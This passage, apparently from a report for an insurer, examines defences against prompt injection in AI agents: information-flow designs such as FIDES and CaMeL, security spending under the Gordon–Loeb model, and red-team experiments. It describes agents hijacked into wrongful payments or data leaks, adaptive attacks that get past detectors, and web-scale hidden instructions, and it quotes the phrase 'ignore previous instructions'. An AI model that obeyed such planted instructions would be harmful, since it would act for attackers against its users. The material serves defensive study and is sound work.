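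If the planning model read a claimant's letter, everything it chose afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the letter under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can ask a second model, which has no tools, to answer a question about the letter in a fixed form such as yes or no. A policy may allow the agent to act on such an answer, since a single yes or no cannot carry an instruction. The answer can still be wrong, even to a question as important as "Is this claim valid?" Developers can already use this design, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced as part of the company's toolkit for building agents.

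### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

Costa and colleagues proved that their labelling method can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. If two copies of the insurer's records differ only in confidential fields, the same sequence of actions has the same publicly visible effect on both, so the agent cannot copy a confidential field to a place where outsiders can see it. The agent's choice of actions can still reveal confidential information. If it emails a cancer specialist only when a file mentions cancer, anyone who sees that the email exists learns the diagnosis. They accepted this gap because closing it would forbid almost every outward action after the agent had read anything confidential.

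The guarantee depends on correct labels. FIDES treats the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted, so an injection that an employee pastes into a request counts as trusted too. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version treats unlabelled data as trusted.

Some harm is possible even when the labels are right. An injected line can distort the staff assistant's summary of an email without triggering any action, and an employee may believe the summary. A model can also make mistakes with trusted data. The claims agent was following the insurer's own instructions when it paid €14,000 in two parts, so labels would not have stopped it. CaMeL checks each action separately, so it is poorly suited to a rule about a whole task, such as never paying the same claim twice. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it with software that works out every path a plan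 could take and tests the rule on all of them before the agent acts. This might have stopped the claims agent, because it would reject a plan with two payments on one claim. It would not reject a second payment in a later plan.

CaMeL has no proof comparable to the one for FIDES. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found ways for confidential information to escape CaMeL's tracking. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave it a computer-checked security proof that covers every program written in it, including those a model writes.

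These designs also make agents less useful. On the banking part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, Costa and colleagues found that an ordinary agent completed 98.8 per cent of tasks without the rules and 37.5 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 52.5 per cent with them. Many of the failures were intended, because the tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file. Across all AgentDojo tasks, Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77 per cent for CaMeL, against 84 per cent without a defence, with nearly three times as much text for the models to process. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent under the FIDES policy completed 33.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 62.5 per cent under a looser policy that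 also tracked where data came from.

Better models recover some of the loss. FIDES completed 41 per cent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 68 per cent with its o1, both now old. But a better model cannot recover tasks that the policy forbids, such as acting on what strangers write, which is most of a claims agent's job. The insurer could use such a design to read and check claims, and have an employee approve the payment.

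### The Gordon–Loeb model of spending

Whichever defence the insurer chooses, some risk will remain, and it has to decide how much to pay to reduce it. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the best-known economic model of this decision in 2002. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. In one version, the probability of a breach after spending *z* is

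S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where *v* is the probability without any extra spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. If a breach costs *L*, the organisation should choose the *z* that makes the net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Take a British company with β = 1, *v* = 0.2, *L* = £5 million and α = 0.00001 per pound. Its expected loss without extra spending is 0.2 × £5 million, or £1 million. It should keep spending until the last pound prevents exactly one pound of expected loss. That point is where αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1, which gives

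z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α = (√10 − 1) / 0.00001 ≈ £216,000

The probability of a breach falls from 20 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, and the expected loss falls to about £316,000. The company is about £468,000 better off after its spending is subtracted.

If α is ten times smaller than in the example, αvL is 1 and the best amount to spend is zero, because the first pound would prevent only one pound of expected loss and each later pound would prevent less. If α is ten times larger than in the example, the best amount falls to £90,000, because the company gets most of the protection cheaply. A large budget therefore does not show that the controls are good.

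The best amount to spend also depends on the formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb's other version, S = v^(αz + 1), gives about £173,000 for the same inputs. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that, in a version of the model, the best amount can be zero both for systems that are already very secure and for very vulnerable ones, where a modest sum achieves too little.

### The 37 per cent rule

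Gordon and Loeb showed that, in both versions, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss. The British company should therefore spend no more than about £368,000, whatever the value of α.

The rule holds whenever no pound cuts the remaining probability by a greater proportion than the pound before it. Suppose that, at the best amount *z*, one more pound cuts the remaining probability *S* by the proportion *r*. That pound saves r × S × L, which must equal £1, so SL = 1/r. Each earlier pound cut the probability by at least the same proportion, so the original probability *v* was at least S × e^(rz). The original expected loss *vL* was then at least e^(rz)/r, so *z* is at most rz/e^(rz) of *vL*. This fraction is largest when rz = 1, so *z* is at most 1/e of the original expected loss. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*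 (2024) cites a 2012 proof by Baryshnikov that the rule holds in a generalised model.

The rule can fail badly when that condition does not hold. Suppose 900 accounts at the British company have access they do not need, each contributes an equal share of the £1 million expected loss, and correcting one costs £1,000. Each correction prevents about £1,111 of expected loss, so the company should correct them all, which costs £900,000, or 90 per cent of the expected loss. This breaks the condition because each correction removes a larger share of the remaining risk, from a nine-hundredth for the first to all of it for the last. In 2006 Jan Willemson published a counterexample in which the best investment was up to 50 per cent of the expected loss, and he got close to 100 per cent by slightly relaxing Gordon and Loeb's assumptions.

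The model also treats the probability of an attack as fixed. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker decides how much to invest too, and a rational defender may spend up to the full loss from a breach, which is £5 million in the example. The original model also leaves out harm to others, such as customers whose medical files leak, and counting that harm raises the best amount to spend. The 37 per cent rule is therefore a useful check on a budget for many small, similar improvements, but a poor reason to reject one large measure that would remove most of a risk.

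### Estimating α for AI controls

The model cannot produce a budget without α, which the company has to supply. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool based on the model, notes that the model's parameters are difficult to estimate for real situations. Comparing companies' spending with their breaches does not easily solve this problem. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more break-ins, probably partly because companies facing more attacks spend more. Researchers have to account for threat and exposure before the benefit of security appears.

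For AI controls, the tests of CaMeL and FIDES measure successful attacks, completed tasks and the amount of text processed, which do not amount to a value of α. A company can make a rough estimate from a control's cost and its effect. Suppose the British company pays £100,000 for a filter against prompt injection, and β = 1 as before. The table shows how much it should spend in total on such measures, depending on how well the filter works:

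| Effect of the £100,000 filter on the probability of a breach | α per pound | Best total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a sixth (20% to 3.3%) | 0.00005 | £121,000 |
| Falls by half (20% to 10%) | 0.00001 | £216,000 |
| Falls by a eleventh (20% to 18.2%) | 0.000001 | Nothing |

The same filter could belong in the first row when researchers test it against a fixed set of attacks and in the last row when attackers change their methods to beat it. The company should therefore ask which kind of test produced a supplier's figure before using it in the formula.

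## Experiments on attacks and defences

How well a filter against prompt injection seems to work depends on who tests it and how hard they try. In most experiments, researchers give an agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and plant an instruction in something it will read along the way. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. They report an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt does. Some use a fixed attack, written before the defence existed, while others use an adaptive attack, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds and tries again.

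### From fixed to adaptive attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI, a centre at NIST, is an early comparison of existing and new attacks. CAISI tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting injection on the AgentDojo tasks. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks. On tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded against the same model in 81 per cent of cases. The new attacks also worked on banking, travel and messaging tasks without being adapted to them.

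In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks against twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions about which text to trust, and some train the model on known attacks. Others put a separate detector in front of the model, or run a hidden check that attackers supposedly do not know about. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Against one model that its developers had trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Attacks got past PIGuard, the toughest of the four detectors, 71 per cent of the time. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent of them.

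Nasr and colleagues gave these attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster writing to an insurer would lack these advantages. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Some of the defences were also meant for jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. The results therefore don't rule out that a detector helps against a lazy attacker, but they do show that an attack success rate near zero on fixed attacks is weak evidence about a determined one.

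### Models without outside protection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents that ran on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

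The 8,648 successes in this experiment are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions, because participants could read the agent's reply before asking for a verdict and submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Participants also saw the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what a single message can achieve, not an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

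The differences between models are more useful to a deployer than the rates. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against the weaker Qwen3 VL worked against Opus 4.5. General ability was a poor guide to resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often as against Kimi. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that organisations can use such comparisons when they choose a model. The insurer could use them for its claims agent, where it picks the model, but probably not for the staff assistant, which comes with its office software.

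Newer models resist the competition's attacks much better. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, by having it compete against defender models, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks replayed from the competition. When GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the model in the same scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. On the hardest attacks and scenarios, which the team had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of attacks. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures. All of them are for the model without the protections that OpenAI adds around it.

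The team also tried GPT-Red on an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A test on one agent can't establish how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on the real agent.

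In November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested seven models in 100 scenarios. The attacker's goal was an arbitrary, harmless action, such as recording a blood pressure reading when the user had asked to book a tutor, so a model could not pass simply by recognising that an action was dangerous. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the first 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios and all 320 in 66 per cent. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 in 10 per cent, and three models with downloadable weights each did so in 1 per cent. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model, so the results do not apply to Google's products.

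Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Argon, and in practically all scenarios when they ran on weaker models. An attack success rate can therefore go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the insurer and its provider change nothing.

Adaptive attackers sometimes find little more than fixed ones. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) gave an AI attacker up to 529 attempts in each of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. It succeeded in six, and the single fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo had already succeeded in four of those. The same method succeeded in 43 per cent of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, a model with downloadable weights. Haiku 5.5 may be very robust, but the attacker ran on Qwen3.6-35B, and the Google experiment suggests that a stronger attacker might have done better.

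### Filters and controls around the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt held three secrets: no defence, five single defences that screened the input or instructed the model, a filter on the output, everything combined, and everything except the output filter. An AI attacker had up to 500 rounds of ten attempts. The five single defences that screened the input or instructed the model all failed, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. Combined without the output filter, they leaked fragments of the instructions in 23 of 5,000 attempts, but no secrets. The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The two configurations that included it had no leaks in 15,000 attempts.

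That zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter blocks replies that contain exact text from the prompt, and the researchers counted only such replies as leaks. A reply that gave the insurer's fraud threshold in words, when the prompt had it in figures, would pass the filter and go uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems. Their result supports an output filter as a cheap way to stop exact copies of secrets such as passwords and access keys. It provides little evidence about the claims agent, where the danger is a wrongful payment and there is no fixed string to look for. Their other recommendation, to keep secrets out of prompts, does not depend on the filter.

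*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using an AI attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked and revised its text six times. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. Controls on the agent's actions worked better. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, was the most effective overall. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted actions, let through 7.7 per cent of attacks.

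More protection did not always make the agents less useful. Even without an attack, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, prevented the agents from completing between a quarter and a half of the tasks they could otherwise complete, because the filters removed harmless content along with suspicious content. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. CaMeL reduced it the most on four of the five models. On these figures, an organisation that chose PIGuard over Progent would get less protection and a less useful agent.

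Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to the document. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43 per cent of cases when the user specified everything, 64 per cent when the agent had to find details such as the amount, and 88 per cent when the document determined what to do. The pattern persisted with PIGuard, but Progent kept the rate low for every kind of task. An employee at the insurer who asks the claims agent to "deal with this letter" therefore leaves the agent more exposed than one who asks it to pay an agreed sum to the account on file. The insurer could reduce that exposure without buying anything by changing the request form.

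Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent again in June 2026, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A standard attack succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases without a defence and 4.2 per cent with Progent. An attack designed around Progent succeeded in 2.6 per cent. Progent uses a language model to write its list of permitted actions, and the adapted attack targeted that model. This change probably made the text less convincing to the agent, so the lower figure does not show that adaptation is harmless. The researchers tried only one adapted attack on one weak model, and in one of their three groups of tasks no attack succeeded even without Progent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent, and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind, but the independent *AutoDojo*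 result is consistent with theirs, which makes the finding more credible.

### Why the rates are not comparable

| Experiment | Target | Attacker | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human testers | Test cases | 11% fixed, 81% new |
| Nasr and colleagues | Twelve defences | Automated search and people | Varies with the defence | Above 90% for most |
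| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 464 people | Attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Deep and colleagues | Output filter | AI attacker | Attempts | 0 of 15,000 |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard and Progent | AI attacker, six revisions | Test cases | 28% and 7.7% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent | One prepared attack | Test cases | 4.2% standard, 2.6% adapted |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | Trained AI attacker | Attempts | Below 4% |
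| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 16 AI agents, up to 320 attempts | Scenarios | 34% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Haiku 5.5 | AI attacker, up to 529 attempts | Scenarios | 6% |

In the last column, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and Gemini 4 Argon (34 per cent) are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second a share of scenarios. Participants in the competition broke Opus 4.5 in 35 per cent of scenarios. The similar scenario rates don't show that the two models are equally safe, since Opus 4.5 faced people and Gemini 4 Argon faced a team of AI agents with a fixed number of attempts.

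The attackers' goals also differed. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because it recognises fraud, even if it has not noticed that the instruction came from the wrong person. Attacks with harmless goals do not prompt this kind of refusal, so they usually succeed more often. They may be the more realistic test for the insurer, because changing a bank account or marking an inspection as complete is routine work for a claims agent, and the action itself would not look wrong to the model.

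### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again, which is why a 1 per cent risk per malicious letter came to 26 per cent over 30 letters. In general, if each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 200.

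Attempts are independent if the result of one does not help predict the next, and the experiments show that this is often false. One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt and the other half cannot be broken. The average rate is 0.5 per cent. After 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken 87 per cent of the first half and none of the second, or 43 per cent overall, compared with 63 per cent if every scenario had the average rate.

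In real tests, success rates also rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Narisetty and colleagues quote test results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, whereas the formula predicts almost 100 per cent.

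An attacker who learns from each failure improves, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In the Google experiment, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87 per cent of scenarios. If every attempt had the same chance of success, it would have resisted 320 attempts in about 74 per cent of scenarios, but it did so in 66 per cent. In the chatbot experiment, the defences that failed leaked almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds and then suddenly leaked all the secrets, so a short test would have missed the failure. The defence that lasted longest had a leak rate of 0.4 per cent after 25 rounds and 3.8 per cent after 277.

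The insurer can use the formula to roughly estimate the risk, provided *p* comes from tests of its own agent and of the particular harm it is concerned about. An average over other people's scenarios could be far too high or too low.

The formula also shows that a test in which no attack succeeds can still miss a serious risk. Suppose the insurer sends its claims agent 100 malicious test letters and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 3 per cent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so the insurer cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 30 real malicious letters a year would have a 60 per cent chance of causing at least one wrongful action. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent attempts without a success rule out only rates above about 3/*n*.

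Counting *n* is difficult because the insurer may not see every attempt. It might notice a claimant who sends 200 strange letters, and it can limit how many documents each claimant submits. But an attacker can practise on the same hosted model elsewhere and send the insurer only the version that works, much as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. Damianakis and Psounis put the time for an attempt against Qwen3.6-35B at about 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so 529 attempts take little more than five minutes. Practice will be less useful to an attacker who does not know the agent's tools and instructions, which is a reason to keep them private but not to rely on their secrecy.

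### What the results support

The experiments give the insurer a good reason to spend first on controls outside the model. Detectors that blocked every fixed attack often failed once attackers adapted, while rules about what an agent may do mostly held. However, the evidence for the rules is weaker than the evidence against the detectors, because the strongest attackers described here, including Google's team of agents and GPT-Red, attacked models and not designs such as CaMeL or Progent. The insurer's cap on the total paid per claim is easier to justify, because the insurer only needs to test whether the payment system enforces the cap, not whether a model can resist persuasion.

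The second use is in testing. The insurer should have somebody attack its agent adaptively before launch, and again when the provider changes the model or attackers get better tools. Besides a rate, it should ask suppliers who attacked, how many attempts they had, whether they knew about the defence, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed. That last figure can be very low. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) mentions a test in which PromptGuard, a detector, blocked nearly every attack, but the agent behind it finished only 16 per cent of its real tasks. The detector had thrown out whole documents that the agent needed.

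The number of attacks a supplier has trained on is a poor measure of security, though the supplier may advertise it. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups, probably because it consisted mostly of rewordings of a few methods, according to Help Net Security. Forty tasks is a small sample, but Damianakis and Psounis found a related problem from the attacker's side. With the same number of attempts on Qwen3.6-35B, one version of their attacker succeeded in 67 per cent of scenarios using 20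 kinds of method, while another succeeded in 43 per cent using 31 kinds. A tester who looks only for the highest success rate could therefore miss many weaknesses.

None of the experiments shows how many criminals will attempt prompt injection. Participants in the competition wanted prizes, and the AI attackers had no alternative method. Someone who wants money from an insurer can also forge an invoice or exaggerate a real loss, and may find that easier. Attackers will also put more effort into an agent that can pay €10,000 than into a chatbot that explains policies.

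The simulated agents also work without a human claims handler, who might notice an odd payment or approve it out of habit after fifty genuine ones. Dziemian and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether the agent's reply concealed the attack, so they did not measure whether a busy employee would have spotted it. The insurer therefore cannot learn from such tests how much protection a second approval would add.

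The experiments measure the burden of a defence only in extra text, extra model calls and lost tasks. They leave out the work of staff who write and maintain the rules, and the time customers wait while someone reviews a blocked claim. They also don't measure losses, because the payments are simulated, so no money is lost and no bank can recall it. None of the experiments gave Progent or an output filter to one group of companies and compared its losses a year later with those of a group without it.

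## Measurements of live systems and breach records

The insurer's expected loss depends partly on how many people try to trick its agent, which no experiment can measure. Researchers have looked for this number in public web pages that contain instructions aimed at AI, collections of breach reports, and the problems that developers of AI software report to one another.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

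Common Crawl is a free public archive of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of its October 2025 edition, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 matches. They accepted matches in the headers that a server sends with a page, because such phrases have no ordinary use there. Two reviewers checked the rest, some individually and some in groups of near-identical cases. More than half of all matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

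The remaining 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An AI agent that read 10,000 random pages a day would encounter such a page roughly every twelve days. Real agents do not browse at random, and the rate was lower on the most popular sites.

The researchers also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which raised the total to 15,387. They left these extra cases out of their estimate of how common the instructions are, because they had searched only for machines that contained such an instruction. They then sorted the full collection by aim, and the counts overlap because some instructions have more than one.

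| Aim | Instructions | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | Output a long series of random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
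| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Website operators had put 78 per cent of the instructions on their own sites, and most of these operators seem to have wanted to stop AI companies from collecting their content. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a publisher who tells a scraper to output random numbers probably sees it as self-defence. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an instruction then.

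The closest parallel to instructions from a dishonest claimant is a small group of 48 that promote job candidates, who also write text for a system that will make a decision about them. But claimants send their letters by post or email, which web crawlers do not reach, so even a perfect scan of the web would not show whether the insurer's own mail contains such instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the instructions directly tell the model to drop its task, and that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of cases. The instructions may be less alike than these figures suggest, because the scan searched for known phrases. It misses disguised wording, most other languages, text inside images and pages that show the instruction only to AI visitors, so the researchers call their count a lower bound.

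### Whether these instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Closed models, such as OpenAI's, did so in 5 of 800 runs.

Models followed the instruction in 3.9 per cent of runs when they received plain text and 1.1 per cent when they received the page's HTML code, which shows that a line is hidden. Part of the difference arose because a fifth of the HTML runs failed when the page was too long for the model. The finding still matters to the insurer if its software extracts plain text from claimants' PDF files, because white letters on a white background then reach the claims agent as ordinary text. The insurer could compare the extracted text with what a person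 sees on the page and send any file where they differ to an employee.

These rates are far below those of the adaptive attacks in the laboratory, probably because most of the web instructions were fixed texts written for any AI that read them. The test also covered only summaries, so it gives little evidence of whether an agent with access to a payment system would have paid.

### Signs of criminal use

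Google searched the same archive specifically for criminal uses. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, its researchers looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Many early matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive takes in 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and that Google covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media.

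The researchers found pranks, attempts to improve a company's search ranking, helpful notes for AI assistants and two kinds of malicious instruction. One asked the AI to send passwords or other data to an attacker, and the other asked it to delete the user's files. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Two points in time are not enough to establish a trend, though at that pace cases would triple in a year. The percentage has no published base, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google did not estimate how common injections are.

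Google's more informative observation is that few of the malicious pages used the working methods for stealing data that security researchers had published in 2025. Criminals usually copy a published method quickly when it is profitable, so this suggests that few of them expected to make money this way in early 2026.

*Fooling AI Agents* describes attacks that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in its own monitoring data. In December 2025 the team reported a page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use. Other pages contained instructions to make payments or destroy data.

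Unit 42 grades each case by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely see whether the attack worked. A "critical" case is therefore one where someone tried to make an AI do something seriously harmful, and the attempt may have failed. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Unit 42's cases are good evidence that criminals have tried prompt injection, but they do not show how often it succeeds.

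### Verizon's breach records

Breach records cover organisations that have already had an incident. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone unauthorised obtained data. If the claims agent paid a fraudster without disclosing any data, Verizon would not count the payment as a breach.

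In Verizon's data, exploited software flaws were the first step in 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. This share excludes employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse, and covers only breaches with a known first step. Phishing accounted for 16 per cent. Stolen credentials fell from 22 per cent to 13, partly because Verizon now counts pretexting, in which an attacker wins the victim's trust with an invented story, as a separate category. Without that change, the share for credentials would have been 16 per cent. Stolen credentials played a part at some stage in 39 per cent of breaches, so the drop is not a reason for the insurer to postpone multi-factor login.

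Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of breaches, up from 30 per cent. Verizon counts breaches that involve a supplier holding the victim's data, a supplier connected to the victim's network, or a flaw in a supplier's product. A single unpatched flaw in bought software can therefore put a breach in both the 31 per cent and the 48 per cent, so the two figures should not be added. The insurer should use the figures for its own sector in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Among 1,300 breaches in finance and insurance, 22 per cent began with a software flaw, 20 per cent with phishing and 15 per cent with stolen credentials. Third parties were involved in 34 per cent.

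These figures are all shares of successful breaches that somebody noticed and that reached one of Verizon's contributors. In an appendix to the full report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake them for probabilities. Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of breaches, but this does not mean that a company has a 48 per cent chance of a ransomware attack. Verizon states a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, which covers only chance variation, not the effect of which organisations contributed data. Verizon also collected more cases in bulk this year from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. One campaign can exploit the same flaw at hundreds of companies, so part of the rise to 31 per cent may be due to how Verizon gathered its data.

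### What the 45 per cent counts

Verizon's most quoted figure on AI is that 45 per cent of employees use it, up from 15 per cent. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents this as the use of unapproved "shadow AI". But the full report counts employees who use any AI platform, authorised or not, on a company device at least once every 15 days. If everyone at the insurer used the approved staff assistant that often, the insurer would score 100 per cent without any shadow AI.

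Verizon also found that 67 per cent of users reached AI services from company devices through non-company accounts, down from 72 per cent. If that share also holds for the regular users, about 30 per cent of all employees regularly use AI through such accounts. That is an upper estimate of regular shadow AI on company devices, since employers may allow some of these accounts.

Verizon also has records from data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential data leaving a company. Shadow AI was the third most common cause of alerts about employees who meant no harm, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Source code was the most common material that staff sent to outside AI services. An insurer with few programmers would probably see a different mix, with more customer letters. The alerts come only from companies that run such software, and they don't show whether anyone misused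 the data that left.

### What developers report

Developers often discuss a security problem in public long before a formal database lists it. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million posts about AI projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only about 1 per cent of the posts contained security keywords, but a trained classifier marked 14 per cent (312,868 posts) as security-related.

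The large total could be well off because it depends on a classifier tested on 100 posts, only 18 of which were about security. The classifier scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a few different answers would have moved that score noticeably.

The researchers then read a sample of 753 posts and identified 32 kinds of problem, which they grouped under software, external tools, models and data. Among the most frequent were two ordinary software problems, conflicts between components and unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads a saved file in a way that lets the file run code. Developers had practical fixes for many software problems, but few for problems in models and data. The claims agent therefore needs the same updates and component checks as the insurer's other software, but patches are less likely to help when the model itself misbehaves.

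Their definition of a security problem includes accidents that make a system unavailable, so some component conflicts may have been just failed installations. Developers also report the problems they can see, such as a conflict that produces an error message, and may miss an agent that follows a hidden instruction while seeming to work normally. This would also help explain OWASP's low incident count for prompt injection. Nguyen and colleagues cite a delay of up to 392 days before a known problem reaches a vulnerability database, so a count made in 2026 partly describes the software of 2025.

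### Why laboratory attacks are rare in the records

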